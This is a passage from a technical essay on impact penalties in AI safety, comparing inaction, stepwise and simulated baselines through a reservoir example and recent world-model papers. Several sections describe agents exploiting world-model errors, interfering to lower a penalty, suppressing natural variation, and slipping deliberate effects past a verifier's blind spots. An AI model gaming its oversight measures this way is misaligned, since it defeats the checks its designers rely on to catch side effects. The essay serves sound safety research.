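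Inaction rollouts do not automatically cancel the model's error. In the method of Krakovna and colleagues, one rollout starts from an observed state and the other from a baseline that a partial model would have to simulate. If the reservoir AI releases 2 cm a day and a tributary missing from the model replaces it, the observed level is 500 cm before and after each release, so both rollouts stay at 500 cm and the penalty is 0. If the model also simulates the release, starting from the previous day's level, the rollouts stay at 498 cm and 500 cm, which gives the correct difference of 2 cm. Attainable utility preservation, as Naiff and Goel write it, already evaluates the action and the no-op from the same state.

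### An omitted effect of the agent's own actions

Now suppose a pump starts whenever the gates open, and draws another 0.5 cm from the reservoir for every centimetre released. The model's builders left this out too. If the AI releases 2 cm a day, the true level falls by 1 cm a day and reaches 490 cm on the tenth day. Without the AI it would have been 520 cm, so the AI's true impact is 30 cm. The simulated comparison gives 20 cm and misses the other 10 cm of impact, because neither of its two simulations contains the pump.

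A measured comparison can do better or worse than this, depending on what the model contains. The true impact is 30 in every row of the next table.

| The model leaves out | Measured comparison | Simulated comparison |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 30 | 30 |
| the tributary | 10 | 30 |
| the pump | 30 | 20 |
| both | 10 | 20 |

A measured comparison detects everything the agent does to the modelled variables, including effects that nobody foresaw, but it needs an accurate model of what happens without the agent. A simulated comparison still works when the model is wrong about the rest of the world, but it detects only the effects that the model predicts. In a safety specification, this difference matters most for unforeseen side effects, which a simulated comparison misses.

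The cancellation can also fail for influences that have nothing to do with the agent. The tributary cancels because it adds 2 cm a day at any water level. If the pump is removed again and the dam has a spillway at 510 cm, which the model also lacks, the no-action level can never rise above 510 cm. An AI that releases 2 cm a day has therefore lowered the reservoir by only 10 cm by the tenth day, while the simulated comparison still gives 20 cm.

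#### How a restart hides past effects

With the stepwise baseline, the pump's effect also disappears from all later comparisons. Over ten days of 2 cm releases, the simulated daily differences add up to 20 cm, which doesn't include the 10 cm that the pump drew. The observed level does reflect that 10 cm, but each new comparison starts both of its simulations from the observed level, so the 10 cm cancels out.

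If the AI then shuts the gates for good, it gets no further penalty, although the reservoir remains 30 cm below its no-action level. Comparing the measured level with the level under inaction from the start would continue to show the full 30 cm difference, provided the model includes the tributary.

Restarting the baseline from the observed state keeps its error small and hides the agent's past, because that state already contains the effects of everything the agent has done. This is harmless for effects that the penalty counted when they happened, but an effect that the model missed at the time will never be penalized.

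### How well do learned models predict the effect of an action?

A simulated comparison depends on predicting the difference that an action makes, and researchers have only recently begun to test learned models on this separately. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) reports failures in a model of a building's ventilation. In one state, according to an emulator of the building, opening an outdoor-air damper wider lowered the carbon dioxide in a room by 63 parts per million within five minutes. The model predicted 970.15 parts per million for both damper settings, so a simulated comparison based on those predictions would give an impact of zero.

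The paper's examples were chosen for their large effects, so they are not typical. But the model predicted practically the same value for both actions in 128 of its 182 errors, so this kind of failure was common on the test.

One possible cause is training data in which the agent always behaves in much the same way. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains that a model can fit such data by predicting what usually happens next and ignoring the action. Imagine a reservoir AI that has released 2 cm every day since it began operating. The level has always stayed at 500 cm, and a model trained on those records may also predict 500 cm for a day with the gates shut. The measured and the simulated comparison would both give zero. The model's usual error score would not reveal the problem, because its predictions for ordinary days would be perfect.

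Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a separate score for the effect of an action. They change the action slightly, compare the predicted change in outcome, Δ̂, with the true change, Δ, and calculate

‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

A constant error in the predicted state does not affect this score. If the test compares a 2 cm release with no release, a reservoir model that lacks only the tributary scores a perfect 0. A model that lacks the pump scores 1/3, because it predicts a 20 cm effect when the actual effect is 30 cm.

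Gaggar and colleagues trained one part of a robot model on 100,000 interactions containing an expert's movements, then retrained it on the same number containing similar movements with random noise added to the actions. The two models predicted states about equally well, but the one trained with noise predicted the effects of actions about 16% more accurately when the robot pushed a cube and about 48% more accurately when it inserted a peg. This suggests that a designer who wants to simulate no-ops should collect data in which the agent sometimes departs from its normal behaviour. The evidence covers only two simulated tasks, and measuring accuracy on the effects of actions requires resetting the world to the same state to try a different action, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

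Another approach builds the distinction into the model. Qing, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ActField*, write the rate at which the state z changes as

f(z) + G(z) · ψ(a)

leaving out some inputs for simplicity. The term f covers what happens independently of the action, ψ turns the action into a set of coefficients, and G determines how those coefficients affect the current state. A zero action makes the second term vanish, so on a robot for which a zero command means doing nothing, f alone generates the no-action future. The model predicted robot motion more accurately than earlier ones on several manipulation benchmarks. The formula does not guarantee that f is right, however. If the robot almost never received a zero command during training, f remains an extrapolation.

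### Starting from what happened

A simulated comparison yields a difference, but measures such as relative reachability need an actual baseline state. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) supplies one by correcting the observed outcome with the model's predicted difference. With the no-op as the alternative action, the estimate is

estimated baseline = observed state + model's prediction for the no-op − model's prediction for the action taken

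In the reservoir without the pump, at 2 cm a day, this is 500 + 500 − 480 = 520 cm, which is the true no-action level. The model could not have predicted that level by itself, but the observed level already includes ten days of inflow, so the model only has to predict how much the releases lowered it.

The paper proves that this estimate is exact whenever the action and the hidden influence add together, and that it is the only rule that is exact in every such world. If the two act as separate forces, they affect each other only through changes in the state, so over a short time h the error is at most proportional to h². A boat steering through a hidden current is the main example.

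In tests on four simulated systems, including a robot hand and a moving container of liquid, models predicted from images what a different action would have done under the same hidden disturbance. Ordinary predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true outcomes, and predictions corrected using the observed outcome explained 86–96%. A perfect simulator that was not given the observed outcome explained about 50%, so observing what happened helped more in these tests than having a perfect model.

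The method's limits match those in the reservoir examples. When the hidden fault scaled the robot hand's commands, as the pump scales the releases, the uncorrected model explained about 41% of the variation, and the version that corrected physical quantities such as joint angles did worse than always predicting the average. The method also failed when there were collisions, for much the same reason that it fails with the spillway.

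In the boat experiment, the correction was almost perfect when the current varied over distances of 1,000 boat lengths and much worse when it varied over about one boat length. How quickly the current changed with time made no difference. The correction depends on the hidden influence affecting both of the worlds being compared in the same way. The stepwise baseline compares reservoir levels one day apart, which will usually meet that condition. The inaction baseline compares levels after years of releases, when the two shorelines may differ so much that rain, seepage and people affect them differently, so the correction helps it less.

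In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting an alternative to a recorded event can also be easier to learn than predicting a new future. A model given the record can copy most of it and mainly has to predict what the action would have changed, while an ordinary model has to reproduce everything the environment might do.

They prove that the second kind of model has the smaller worst-case error if the environment's effects are large enough compared with the action's:

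E² > 48A²(3i + 4)(1 + log|Ω|)

A is an upper bound on how far a change of action can move the next state, E is a distance by which the environment alone can move it, i is the number of earlier steps, and |Ω| is the number of candidate models. With a million candidates and i at 0, the condition requires E to be about 53 times A. For a release of 2 cm, the weather would have to be able to change the reservoir's level by more than a metre in a day. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the advantage can appear when E is much smaller relative to A.

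It did appear in their experiments, one of which used a browser game where a dinosaur has to jump over or duck under obstacles that arrive at random. Kim and colleagues recorded what happened when the dinosaur stood still, then asked what the next image would have shown if it had jumped. The model that started from the record changed the dinosaur and mostly left the obstacles alone, and its average pixel error on the obstacles was 2.34. The ordinary model often added new obstacles, and its error was 9.57. Agents trained with the record-based predictions hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with the ordinary ones, though the 7.9% figure varied greatly between training runs.

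The game also shows that a designer does not need pairs of recordings with the same obstacles and different actions. Kim and colleagues trained an ordinary image-generating model and ran it backwards to find the random input that would have produced the recorded image. They then ran it forwards from that input with the other action. If the model is wrong only about how often each random input occurs, that error cancels between the two runs.

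*Counterfactual World Models* proves results about training policies that transfer to impact penalties with one reservation. In training, any causal account consistent with the data gives the right signal on average. But an impact penalty scores one particular history, and two accounts that fit the same data can disagree about what would have happened in it. The paper proves that no amount of ordinary data can settle such a disagreement, so the designer has to assume something about how the omitted influences act, for instance that they add to the agent's effect rather than scale it.

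### What each baseline requires of the model

Vika's remark that inaction rollouts need only a model of the no-op holds for rollouts that start from the observed state, but these have the same weakness as measured comparisons. The model must also predict the effects of the agent's last action to cancel the error from an omitted tributary, or the effects of every action since deployment if the baseline is inaction from the start.

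| Baseline | Comparison | What the model must predict | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | measured | nothing; a record of the first day is enough | counts all natural change as impact |
| Inaction | measured | the no-op, over the whole deployment | baseline error of up to e(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1) |
| Inaction | simulated | the no-op and all the agent's actions, over the whole deployment | misses unmodelled effects of the agent; shared errors cancel less as the two worlds move apart |
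| Stepwise inaction | measured | one no-op from each state the agent visits | error of up to e per comparison, which can add up over steps |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | measured start, then simulated | the no-op in every state that either rollout reaches | keeps the error from the start, and further errors can grow along both rollouts |
| Stepwise inaction | simulated | one no-op and the agent's last action, from the same observed state | misses unmodelled effects, which then become part of the next baseline |

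## What does an agent do when its baseline is wrong?

The missing tributary gives the reservoir AI a reason to open the gates even if nobody needs the water. Other gaps in a model create other incentives, some of them worse. The argument for these incentives is mostly theoretical, because nobody appears to have trained an agent on a no-action model that permanently lacks part of its world. But recent tests show that learned world models do make the errors that would create these incentives.

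### When the model omits a source of change

In the reservoir example, leaving the tributary out of the model made the inaction baseline the same as the starting-state baseline. This happens to any variable when the model leaves out whatever would have changed it, and the agent again has an incentive to interfere.

The Sushi board shows this if we reduce it to three states: the dish is on the belt, off the belt or eaten. The agent can take the dish off the belt and put it back, but nobody can restore the dish once it is eaten. If the no-action model leaves out the diner, the simulated dish travels to the end of the belt and stays there uneaten. If the model leaves out the belt instead, the simulated dish stays on its first square, also uneaten. The table gives the undiscounted relative reachability penalty for each later step, assuming the agent correctly knows which states it can reach.

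| No-action model | Measure counts | Penalty if the diner eats | Penalty if the agent takes the dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | losses | 0 | 0 |
| Complete | losses and gains | 0 | 2/3 |
| Lacks the diner or the belt | losses | 2/3 | 0 |
| Lacks the diner or the belt | losses and gains | 2/3 | 0 |

The agent never gains by taking the dish when its model is complete, but with either gap in the model, taking the dish avoids a penalty of 2/3 per step, which is enough to determine its route.

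The stepwise baseline doesn't prevent this. Just before the meal, the simulation starts with the dish where it was observed, at the end of the belt, and predicts it will still be there one step later. The diner eats it, so the agent gets a penalty of 2/3. The agent gets this penalty only once, instead of at every later step, but it can still avoid the penalty by taking the dish earlier.

A simulated comparison removes the incentive, because the dish stays uneaten in both simulations if the agent leaves it alone. But it also doesn't penalize taking the dish, because the model contains no diner who could go hungry. The agent is then as likely to take the dish as an agent with no penalty.

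Learned models can predict little or no movement even when their training data contain plenty of it. *DriftWorld* (2026) adds a term to its training objective to stop a video model from ignoring the action and predicting little change from the current image. It also gives moving regions more weight, because otherwise the static background can dominate the objective. The traffic models that Zhang and colleagues tested had a related fault, often dropping the car that came out of the side street from their predictions. If a designer used such a forecast as a baseline, the penalty would attribute that car's arrival to the agent.

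### When the model predicts a loss that would not happen

Suppose an old footbridge crosses the river below the dam. Engineers have strengthened it, but the model's builders don't know this, so the model predicts that the bridge will collapse on the third day. The bridge would actually survive the whole trial if the gates stayed shut, but a sudden large release of water would destroy it. The AI can earn 1 extra point by making such a release.

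With the inaction baseline and a measure that counts only losses, the AI gets no penalty for destroying the bridge after the third day, because the bridge is missing from the baseline too. It therefore makes the release for any gain, however large λ is. If the measure also counts gains, the standing bridge counts as a deviation. Destroying it lowers the penalty, so the AI has a reason to do so even without the extra point, and a larger λ strengthens that incentive. The example of the coffee on the winding road had the same problem, but there the prediction of a crash was correct.

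The stepwise baseline limits the damage to the days on which the model predicts a collapse, because each new simulation starts from the real bridge, which is still standing. Comparing two simulations does not limit the damage in this way. On the third day the simulated bridge collapses with or without the release, so the model predicts that the release has no effect on the bridge.

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, found false losses of this kind in a learned model of a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. On games played by a policy trained in such models, the model predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as occurred. These forecasts used the players' recorded actions rather than no-ops. But if a no-action baseline had the same fault, an agent could escape the penalty for destroying many towers that would otherwise have stood.

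World models can also predict movement under a no-op. *Action Forcing* (2026) gave several video world models a command to keep the viewpoint still in 32 scenes. The viewpoint moved anyway in 75% of runs with Astra, 44% with Yume and 22% with WorldCam. If such a prediction were the baseline, a robot would be penalized for standing still and could lower its penalty by moving as the model predicted. The method that *Action Forcing* proposes had no such failures, so better training can fix at least this error in the no-op prediction.

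### When the predicted state cannot occur

A forecast can also combine facts that never occur together. Suppose the dam has a meter that counts all the water flowing into the reservoir and cannot run backwards. The model lacks the tributary, so its no-action forecast always has the meter at zero. The real meter shows 2 cm after the first day and 20 cm after the tenth, and releasing water cannot bring it back to zero.

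No policy can reach the predicted state, so the unreachability penalty stays at its maximum of 1 at every step and penalises only time, as it did on the Sushi board with the starting-state baseline. If a task ends when the agent reaches its goal, this can make the agent less careful. Suppose a route that breaks a vase takes 8 steps and a route around it takes 10. The penalties are 8λ and 10λ, so raising λ to protect the vase strengthens the agent's incentive to take the route that breaks it.

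Relative reachability can fail in the opposite direction. In Krakovna and colleagues' code, the agent initially treats each state as able to reach only itself, and it adds connections as it observes moves. It never visits an impossible baseline state, so it never learns what that state could reach. The only state it can count as lost is the baseline state itself. The penalty is therefore tiny, at 1 divided by the number of states, and it gives no guidance because it is the same whatever the agent does. A designer who calculates reachability from a model avoids this problem, but has to rely on the model for what could follow from an impossible state.

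*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) notes that large generative world models still produce impossible events, such as objects passing through solid surfaces or vanishing between frames. One such object in a no-action forecast makes the whole predicted state unreachable.

### When every action seems to change everything

Some environments are so sensitive that any action leads to a very different future. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such environments an agent with an impact penalty will do nothing unless the penalty's weight, λ, is small, and that a small λ may not prevent harmful side effects. They call this pressure to do nothing an inaction incentive. It can occur even with a perfect model, because some real systems, such as the weather, are sensitive to small disturbances.

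An imperfect model can create the same incentive in a calm environment. Suppose an action changes some variable by 1 unit, and the real effect shrinks by 10% at each step. After 20 steps, about 0.12 units remain. If the model instead predicts that the effect grows by 10% at each step, a simulated comparison gives about 6.7 units.

Adjusting λ may not help. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for doing a task quickly and breaking a vase, or 9 for taking a detour that avoids the vase. The broken vase counts as one unit of deviation. Either route also appears to cause D units of harmless change, while an idle agent causes none. The agent prefers the detour to the quick route only if λ is above 1, and to doing nothing only if λ is below 9/D, so no value of λ makes it choose the detour when D is 9 or more.

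| Harmless deviation D | Values of λ that give the desired behaviour |
|---|---|
| 2 | between 1 and 4.5 |
| 8 | between 1 and 1.125 |
| 9 or more | none |

Lindner and colleagues warn that designers can miss such a narrow range. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent begins to work. If D is 8 and the designer tries λ values of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, the agent stays idle at the first four and breaks the vase at the fifth. Armstrong and Levinstein had already noted that the useful range could be very small and hard to find safely.

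How serious the problem is depends on which actions appear to change everything. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. The agent can still do most of its work if only atypical actions appear to have this effect, but it can do almost nothing if moving does.

Describing the world in less detail might help by leaving out small disturbances, but some of these grow until they affect the weather, which even a coarse description would include. Lindner and colleagues also reject limiting the agent's ability to predict, because it needs that ability to avoid real side effects. They want a deviation measure that ignores an ordinary change in the weather but penalises causing a hurricane.

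An impact penalty encourages an agent to do nothing only if doing nothing keeps the penalty low. When the penalty compares measured outcomes with a badly wrong forecast, an idle agent also deviates from the baseline. If the error adds the same amount to every policy's penalty, it doesn't affect the agent's choice. But a verifier with a fixed cap on deviation would still reject every policy, including the idle one.

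### How search favours underestimated impact

An agent that searches for actions with a low penalty tends to favor those whose impact its model underestimates, even if the model's errors average zero.

Suppose an agent can do its task with a plan that has a true impact of 5 units, which its world model predicts exactly. Other plans would also work, but they affect parts of the world the model represents poorly. Each of these has a true impact of 15, and the model's estimates of their impacts have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 6. All the plans earn the same reward, so the agent picks the one with the lowest estimated impact.

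A single poorly modelled plan has about a 5% chance of appearing better than the well-modelled one. With 20 such plans, the chance that at least one appears better is 62%, and with 100 it is 99%. A more thorough search therefore makes the agent more likely to choose a plan with three times the impact. An average error of zero over all plans is a poor guide to the error for the plan the agent selects.

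*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general result. Let J be the expected discounted reward of a policy in the real world, and Ĵ its expected reward in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

An agent that used the model to choose between these two policies would pick the worse one. The paper proves that such a pair exists in any world with finitely many states and actions, provided the agent can vary its action probabilities slightly in every direction. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies in their true order, and cases where J or Ĵ is the same for every policy.

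The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises J and lowers Ĵ, the old and new policies form an exploitable pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two rankings must be the same. The result holds even if the agent can choose only among nearly optimal policies.

The same theorem covers reward functions that differ from the true one. This matters for impact penalties because an agent scored against a baseline from a faulty simulation has the wrong reward, even if it acts in the real world. An agent that plans inside a faulty model has the wrong picture of the world instead. The theorem should apply to both cases if the designer treats the baseline as part of the state.

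The theorem doesn't show that the difference between the policies is large or that an agent will find them. The paper therefore also limits how large the disagreement can be. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the model's and the world's probabilities for any event at the next step. No pair of policies can then be ranked in opposite orders by more than ε in both the world and the model if

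1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

With γ at 0.9, disagreements are at most about 100δ, and with γ at 0.99, at most about 10,000δ. If δ is 0.001, those limits are about 0.1 out of a possible total reward of 10 in the first case and 10 out of 100 in the second.

This offers little reassurance when a model omits a steady influence. The reservoir model predicts the wrong level every day, so δ is 1. With γ at 0.9, even the paper's exact bound allows disagreements of up to 9 points out of 10.

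### Agents in learned world models

Kieto's experiment shows how such errors can mislead an agent during training. Kieto trained the policy entirely inside the world model and tested it in the real game. In two early runs, it rose to about 30 wins out of 60 games, then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. None of Kieto's measurements inside the model closely tracked the decline. In the real game, the policy's kills and deaths fell along with its wins because it was learning to avoid fights. The model rewarded safe play too much, and a penalty for dying encouraged it further.

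The model had predicted the right number of tower falls on its original training data, but its errors became serious in the situations the new policy created. When Kieto retrained it on the policy's recent games, the number of predicted falls dropped from 1.79 to 1.16 times the real number. In a controlled comparison, policies trained in the updated model won 58.2% of games on one side of the map, compared with 49.0% for those trained in the old one.

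Even the updated model predicted only 42% as many hero deaths as occurred. In the real game, the policy had 3.3 deaths for every kill. Kieto suggests that the policy exploited the model's error, but hasn't tested whether a more accurate model of deaths would change its behaviour. An impact penalty that used these predictions would miss more than half the deaths.

Robot world models can similarly mistake failure for success. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot movements, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and used released world models to predict the results. One model predicted success (a value above 0.5) for 79% of one set of 484 failures. It ranked successes above failures about half the time, as random guessing would.

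Training on the altered movements reduced the share of failures that looked like successes to 30%. It also raised the share of successes that the model wrongly predicted would fail, from 31% to 38%. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model predicting failure more often, though it also became better at distinguishing failures from successes.

*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) reports that a learned predictor underestimated the visible effects of alternative actions in a simple two-dimensional environment. A comparison simulated with such a model would underestimate the agent's impact. The test covered only one environment over a short period, so it doesn't show how common this error is.

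In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how training inside a world model can reward a robot for a success that happens only in the model, such as a grasp that fails on the real robot. They reduced the problem by starting many simulated attempts near the difficult part of a task and updating the model after the policy changed. Average success on three tasks with a real robot arm rose from 51.1% to 80.0% after this training, compared with 64.5% for an earlier method that also trained inside a world model.

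An optimising agent doesn't always find serious errors in its model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing upright. The agent looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, which probably limited its opportunities to exploit the model. The reservoir AI could also replan every day, but it would make the same mistake each time because the tributary would still be missing from its model.

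Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that exploitation is concentrated where a model has little training data and is therefore uncertain. They measure this uncertainty by training several copies of a model and checking where their predictions differ. These differences can reveal a gap in the data, but if the tributary is missing from every copy, they will all predict the same wrong level.

These studies show that optimisation can exploit a learned model's errors to obtain reward. It is reasonable to expect the same when an agent tries to reduce an impact penalty, but none of the studies trained an agent with one, and nobody has measured how strong the effect would be.

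### A test with an estimated baseline

The closest test is Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 experiment, in which the agent assumed that a no-op would change nothing wherever it had not yet tried one. This is the same error as leaving out the diner or the belt, but here the agent could correct it by trying the no-op.

With this estimated baseline, the average number of interferences per episode over 50 training runs fell from 0.64 to 0.05 when a neural network approximated the values of future tasks. It fell to zero when the agent calculated those values exactly, so the remaining interference probably comes from the network's errors rather than errors in the baseline.

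These figures compare an estimated baseline with no baseline. The paper reports only that estimated and exact baselines gave similar results, without giving separate numbers.

The baseline was also easy to learn on these boards. The agent had five possible actions, one of them the no-op. If it chose at random, the chance of never trying the no-op in 50 visits to a state would be about 1 in 70,000. The agent trained on the Sushi board for 50,000 episodes, each starting with the same dish on the same belt, whereas the operators of a real reservoir cannot replay the same ten days.

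The other four boards had nothing that moved on its own, so the assumption of no change was correct from the start. On those boards, the network-based agent caused the same average number of side effects with and without a baseline, from 0.12 on the Vase board to 1.04 on the largest puzzle. Only the Sushi board could show the effect of a missing process, and it had just one predictable chain of events to learn.

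A stronger test would permanently remove the diner from the no-action model but keep them in the real environment, so that no amount of practice could correct the baseline. According to the three-state calculation, the agent would start taking the dish again, but nobody appears to have run this experiment.

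## Should the comparison be with one no-action world or with a distribution of them?

In the reservoir example, the same amount of water flows in every day, so ten days of inaction can end in only one way. Inaction can end in several ways when the outcome depends on something less regular, such as rain or people. Krakovna and colleagues give an example in an appendix to their 2020 paper. A person walks into a room where an agent is standing still, and 10% of the time the person knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop the person in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

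One option is to average over the possible no-action worlds. This gives a baseline of 0.1 broken vases, though none of those worlds contains 0.1 broken vases. The table compares this baseline with what would have happened on that particular day and with the overall probability of a broken vase. Deviations are averages over many days, and a broken vase counts as one unit.

| What the agent does | Deviation from the average | Deviation from the same day without the agent | Change in the odds |
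|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the person out | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Breaks the vase every day | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Changes which days the vase breaks, but not how often | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 |

An agent that does nothing is 0.1 away from the average on nine days out of ten and 0.9 away on the tenth, so its expected distance is 0.18. It can lower this to 0.10 by keeping the person out of the room. Measuring distance from the average therefore brings back the interference that the inaction baseline was supposed to prevent.

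Krakovna and colleagues want to compare the agent's effects with the no-action outcome on the particular day instead, by conditioning on the random seed. A simulator generates all its chance events from this number, so the same seed always produces the same clumsy or careful visitor. Under their refined definition, an interference incentive exists if the baseline policy is not the best one for a given seed when there is no task. Once the seed is fixed, the world is deterministic, so their earlier proof should apply to each seed separately. But they say it is "unclear how this could be implemented in practice outside simulated environments".

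### Sharing a seed inside the model

A formal world model is a simulator, so a verifier can run it twice with the same seed, once with the agent's actions and once without.

Suppose rain adds a random amount of water to the reservoir each day, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the days are independent, the level on the tenth day has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 cm. For a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation s, two independent draws differ on average by

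2s/√π ≈ 1.13s

Two simulations with different rain would therefore end about 3.6 cm apart even if the AI never touched the gates. With a shared seed, both get the same rain, so the difference is zero.

Independent rain also hides real effects. If the AI lowers the reservoir by 2 cm, the average gap, and so the penalty, rises only from 3.57 cm to 3.92 cm. Running more simulations doesn't help, because the penalty takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging. And if the AI could hold the level at its average, the average gap would fall to 0.80s, or 2.5 cm, so the AI would lower its penalty by suppressing natural variation, just as the agent in the room does by keeping the person out.

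In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of shared randomness in training language models that answer questions by searching documents. To test whether a search query had helped, they reran the episode from that point with a different query and compared the results. With fresh random numbers, 21.7% of the credit they assigned had the wrong sign, making helpful decisions look harmful or the reverse. Reusing the original random numbers reduced this to 6.9%. In their setting, both methods give the right average effect, and sharing only reduces the number of reruns needed. Sharing matters more for an impact penalty that counts the size of each difference, because it changes the value the penalty converges to.

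Two runs that share a seed can still get different rain. A simulator usually reads its random numbers in order from one long list. Suppose the reservoir model uses one of them for friction each time the gates move. The gates never move in the no-action run, so once they move in the other run, the two runs use different numbers for rain. Surio and colleagues found the same problem when a rerun produced a longer or shorter piece of text. They solved it by tying each random number to a fixed place in the episode. In the reservoir model, the rain on day six would then use the same number whatever the gates had done before.

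Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, apply the idea to world models that generate video. They tie the random numbers to time steps and change only the actions. In a small grid-world illustration, the parts of the scene that the action could not affect stayed almost identical. Without shared random numbers, those parts changed too, and model errors could not be distinguished from chance. This shows that the method can work, but they have not yet tested it on a full-sized video model. *CG-World* (2026), a dataset for world models, reserves the label "strict counterfactual" for branches that start from a recorded history and keep the outside conditions fixed.

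A difference of zero between two runs can also mean that the model fails to distinguish the actions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, call this counterfactual collapse. A robot's push might move an object hidden behind a screen without changing the camera image. A model trained to predict images can then treat pushing and not pushing as the same.

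Zhou and Zhang trained a model to keep such futures apart even when they look alike. Success rose from 65.1% for the best earlier type of model to 74.6% on a pushing task, and from 67.3% to 78.9% in a maze with identical-looking corridors. On a kitchen task, the share of failures in which the planner chose a plan that looked good only in the model fell from 18.4% to 9.7%. Some of the gain may come from information about hidden outcomes, which their training took from the simulator and the earlier models did not get, rather than from the method. They do not claim that the model recovers what would have happened in an individual case.

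### The rain that fell

The seed determines the rain in the model, not the rain that fell on the real reservoir. If a storm arrived on day six, a simulation with an arbitrary seed will probably have no storm that day. The observed and simulated levels are again two independent draws, so an idle AI gets an average deviation of 1.13s even if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

If someone measured the rain, the verifier can use the recorded amounts in both simulations instead of random ones. This works only for variables in the model. If the model leaves out a tributary, the verifier can't enter its real flow, and no random seed represents it.

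Comparing two simulations avoids this problem but, as with the pump, misses effects that the model doesn't predict.

### Comparing the odds instead

The case against matching individual histories is strongest in a chaotic world. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of that, votes for Alice instead of Bob, so Alice wins. Without the AI, the country would have had a different leader. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this should still count as low impact, because many small things could have swung such a close election. They want to penalise changes that one could have predicted from the fact that the AI was on.

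Sharing a seed doesn't help here. Two simulations that begin with the same weather and differ by one breakfast will drift apart until they are as different as two unrelated runs, and the average gap returns to about 1.13s. By the definition used so far, this gap is real impact because the AI's action caused it, but a comparison of odds is designed to exclude it.

For chaotic environments, Lindner and colleagues recommend using a distribution as the baseline instead of a single trajectory. The distribution would give the probability of each state if the agent followed the baseline policy. The penalty would measure how far these probabilities differ from those given the agent's real actions, after averaging over every disturbance the agent did not cause. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had implemented this.

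Armstrong and Levinstein had already proposed a formula. If it distinguished worlds atom by atom, no world could occur both with and without the AI, so they first describe each world by a limited set of variables and treat worlds with the same values as equal. This is called coarse-graining. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. With v standing for one complete set of values, the penalty is

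R = max over v of |P(v | AI on) − P(v | AI never on)|

They suggest using millions or even billions of variables, so that the AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates their probabilities. The list must exclude anything directly tied to whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use, but it could include the electricity use of a whole county.

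Because this formula takes a maximum, R is large when the AI makes the future predictable but can be very small when the AI replaces many possible outcomes with many others. Suppose the world without the AI is equally likely to end in any of 1,000 states, and the AI replaces these with 1,000 different states, again equally likely. R is only 0.001, even though nothing that could have happened before is still possible. If the AI instead steers the world into one chosen state, R is at least 0.999. Total variation distance, a standard measure equal to half the sum of the differences, would be 1 in the first case. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the maximum, but they also warn that two distributions can have a similar general shape even when one of them describes a world that the AI has optimised for its own goal.

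#### When the odds stay the same

The last row of the first table shows the opposite failure from the election example. The vase breaks on 10% of days with or without the agent, so comparing the odds shows no impact. Yet on one day in ten, the agent causes a breakage that would not otherwise have happened.

Whether this matters may depend on what the agent could foresee. Suppose two villages lie below the dam, and a storm is equally likely to flood either one. An AI reads the forecast, works out which village is in danger and diverts the water to the other. Before the forecast, each village has a one-in-two chance of flooding, with or without the AI. After the forecast, the AI changes one village's chance from 0 to 1 and the other's from 1 to 0. Comparing the odds reveals the diversion only if they are calculated from everything the AI knew when it acted.

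Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty can meet this condition because it uses the AI's own probabilities. A verifier with a partial world model may not meet it. If the AI reads forecasts but the verifier's model has no variable for them, that model gives each village a 50% chance in both worlds, and the diversion incurs no penalty.

Gaps in the model also make the predicted distributions wider, so they overlap more. For example, suppose a release lowers the reservoir by 2 cm. If the model's forecast has a standard deviation of 3.2 cm, the total variation distance between the distributions with and without the release is about 0.25. If the standard deviation is 10 cm, the distance is 0.08. The release has the same effect on the water, but its measured impact is about a third as large under the worse model. Armstrong and Levinstein count this blurring as an advantage, since it separates small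 accidental effects from large deliberate ones. It is also a risk for a verifier, because a poor enough model can make almost any action look harmless.

Comparing odds also rules out a measured comparison in the ordinary sense, because the real reservoir has only one level on the tenth day, not a distribution of levels. Both sets of odds have to come from the model, so the comparison is simulated and has the same blind spot.

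### Equal predictions, different effects

To compare individual histories, a designer has to know which no-action world belongs to which real day. Two papers from November 2026 prove that the designer cannot learn this from ordinary records, however many there are.

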